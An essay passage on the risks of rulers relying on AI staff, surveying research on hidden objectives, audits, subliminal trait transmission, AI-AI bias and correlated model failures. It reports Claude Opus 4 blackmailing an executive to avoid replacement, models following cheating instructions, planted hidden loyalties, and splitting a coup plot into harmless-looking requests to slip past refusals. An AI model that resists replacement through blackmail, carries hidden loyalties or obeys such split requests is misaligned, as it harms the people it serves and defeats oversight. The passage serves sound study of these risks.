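Researchers have tested whether auditors could find something similar. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model whose secret aim was to please the automated graders used in training, including by exploiting their known mistakes. Four teams then had up to three days to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

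Four teams are a very small sample, but the result suggests that access matters a great deal. A ruler who rents a model has the same kind of access as the fourth team. One who downloads it has the weights but usually not the training data, so his access is somewhere in between. Unlike a ruler, the auditors also knew there was something to find.

A ruler can ask a model many questions and still miss a hidden loyalty. If the loyalty affects the model's behavior in one situation out of 10,000, a ruler who tests 10,000 situations at random still has about a 37 percent chance of missing it. If it appears only during a succession crisis and his testers never simulate one, he will miss it however many tests he runs.

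In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the danger of misalignment, meaning goals that a model's makers did not intend. Anthropic had judged the risk of a catastrophe to be low as of July. METR thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring.

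METR's main reason for reassurance would not help a ruler who wanted an AI army, because he would be buying the systems for their ability to do harm. The review concerned unintended goals, and a loyalty that someone had planted and tried to hide could be even harder to find.

A sultan had no way to inspect a vizier's mind. A ruler can test the same AI system with a thousand staged opportunities for betrayal, then restore it so that it remembers none of them. Loyalty may therefore be easier to verify in AI staff than it was in mamluks, but verification may still not be good enough, because a single hidden loyalty could affect the whole government.

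### Would models refuse to help?

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. It says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed the help of "many hands", such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and to refuse to help with such seizures, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process was fair, whether courts or voters can still hold the person using the power to account, and whether the action is open or secret.

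A private company whose model refuses some orders would have decided when a state's servants should disobey. A dictator would regard these refusals as a defect, but a parliament might choose the model because of them.

Anthropic also tells Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, so Claude may decline to take part in something but should not sabotage its own retraining. If Anthropic decided that Claude should help with coups, it could train away Claude's refusal. The owner of a downloaded model could try to remove the same refusal from that model.

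A plotter might be able to use AI staff without retraining them, by dividing his plan into requests that could each look harmless. He could ask one copy of a model for a list of judges' addresses, another for a plan of road closures and a third for a speech about public order. Soldiers can also receive misleading orders, but they talk to one another in the barracks and may have worked out what is happening by evening.

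The evidence on whether models act on such rules comes mostly from smaller offenses. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues used a game in which people earned more by reporting higher dice rolls. Participants could delegate the reporting to another person or to a language model. When the instructions called for outright cheating, most of the human agents did not fully comply, but the models usually did. Of the warnings the researchers then tested, a specific ban in the user's own instructions reduced cheating most, but a user who wanted to cheat would be unlikely to include one.

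Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in fictional companies. In one test, a model read company emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. Explicit instructions not to do such things made harmful behavior less common but did not end it.

All these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may behave much better. Lying about dice is also very different from helping to overthrow a government, and many people who would falsify an expense claim would refuse to arrest a judge. But the dice experiment compared people and models directly, and people were the better check. A more useful test would give models a long series of ordinary-looking orders that together removed a parliament's power, and record when, if ever, they stopped obeying.

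### Something like kin

AI systems have no parents, but many are related because developers often make several models by training one base model further. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found an odd consequence of this shared origin in *Subliminal Learning* (2025).

Researchers told a model, the "teacher", that it loved owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not in the right format and trained a second copy of the original model, the "student", on the numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 12 percent of the time before the training and more than 60 percent of the time afterward, although the word "owl" never appeared in the training data.

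Worse traits also passed between the models. When earlier training had made the teacher malicious, the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model.

The effect usually disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that both start with the same weights, and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step of size η toward those outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

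Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which can never be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject at all therefore moves the student toward the teacher, or at worst leaves it no further away. If the two models start with different weights, the same J no longer describes both and the argument fails.

The effect can be fragile. Simon Schrodi and colleagues report in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. Shared ancestry may not always be necessary. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), Ishaq Aden-Ali, Noah Golowich and colleagues selected examples from an ordinary dataset so that a model trained on them picked up a trait that no single example showed. Their selections also worked on models with different designs.

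The student acquires the teacher's preference for owls, but this is not family loyalty, because nothing in the experiment suggests that the student recognizes the teacher or would do it a favor. The danger for a ruler is that a fault or a hidden loyalty could spread from one model to another through data that looks harmless.

Favoritism is closer to what worried Chinese emperors. Walter Laurito and colleagues tested for it in *AI–AI Bias* (2025). They gave language models two descriptions of the same thing, one by a person and one by a model, and asked them to choose. They showed each pair in both orders, because some models tended to pick whichever came first. Thirteen human research assistants faced similar choices. The table shows how often each preferred the version written by OpenAI's GPT-4.

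| What the text described | GPT-4's choices | Human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Products for sale | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

People also preferred the AI version of the papers and films, so part of the model's preference may reflect better writing. That doesn't explain the results for products, where people usually chose the human version. But the models were not told who had written what. They may have favored a familiar style, much as an examiner might favor candidates taught by his old tutor. To show anything like family loyalty, a model would have to recognize that another model was involved and help it at some cost to its own task.

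The practical effect could still resemble favoritism, even if nobody paid a bribe. If an AI system scored bids for public contracts, as Rama hopes Diella will help to do, companies that wrote their bids with AI might have an advantage.

### When every copy fails at once

Chinese magistrates were too far apart to revolt together easily, but copies of one AI model share the same training and therefore the same mistakes.

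Suppose a ruler has 100 officials, each with a 5 percent chance of joining a plot that needs 50 of them. If they decide independently, about five will join and the plot has practically no chance. If they are 100 copies of one model that all respond in the same way, the average number who join is still five, but there is a 5 percent chance that all 100 will join.

Real cases fall between these extremes. Officials can coordinate, as the Turks at Samarra did. Copies of a model see different documents, and their answers usually involve some randomness. But a planted loyalty could give all the copies the same signal to act on, so they would not need to meet or persuade each other.

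An accidental fault could spread in the same way. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A bad update to a government's AI staff could stop its tax offices and its police at the same time.

A major advantage of identical copies is that a fault found in one can be corrected in all of them. *AGI and Lock-in* proposed comparing copies, which would catch one that someone had altered later but not a hidden loyalty present from the start, because all the copies would share it.

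A ruler could instead buy models from several makers and have them check one another, but this would help less than it seems. Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Shared mistakes on a test do not prove that models would share a loyalty, and a loyalty planted at one company would probably not appear in a rival's model. But each added supplier would give the ruler another group of developers to trust.
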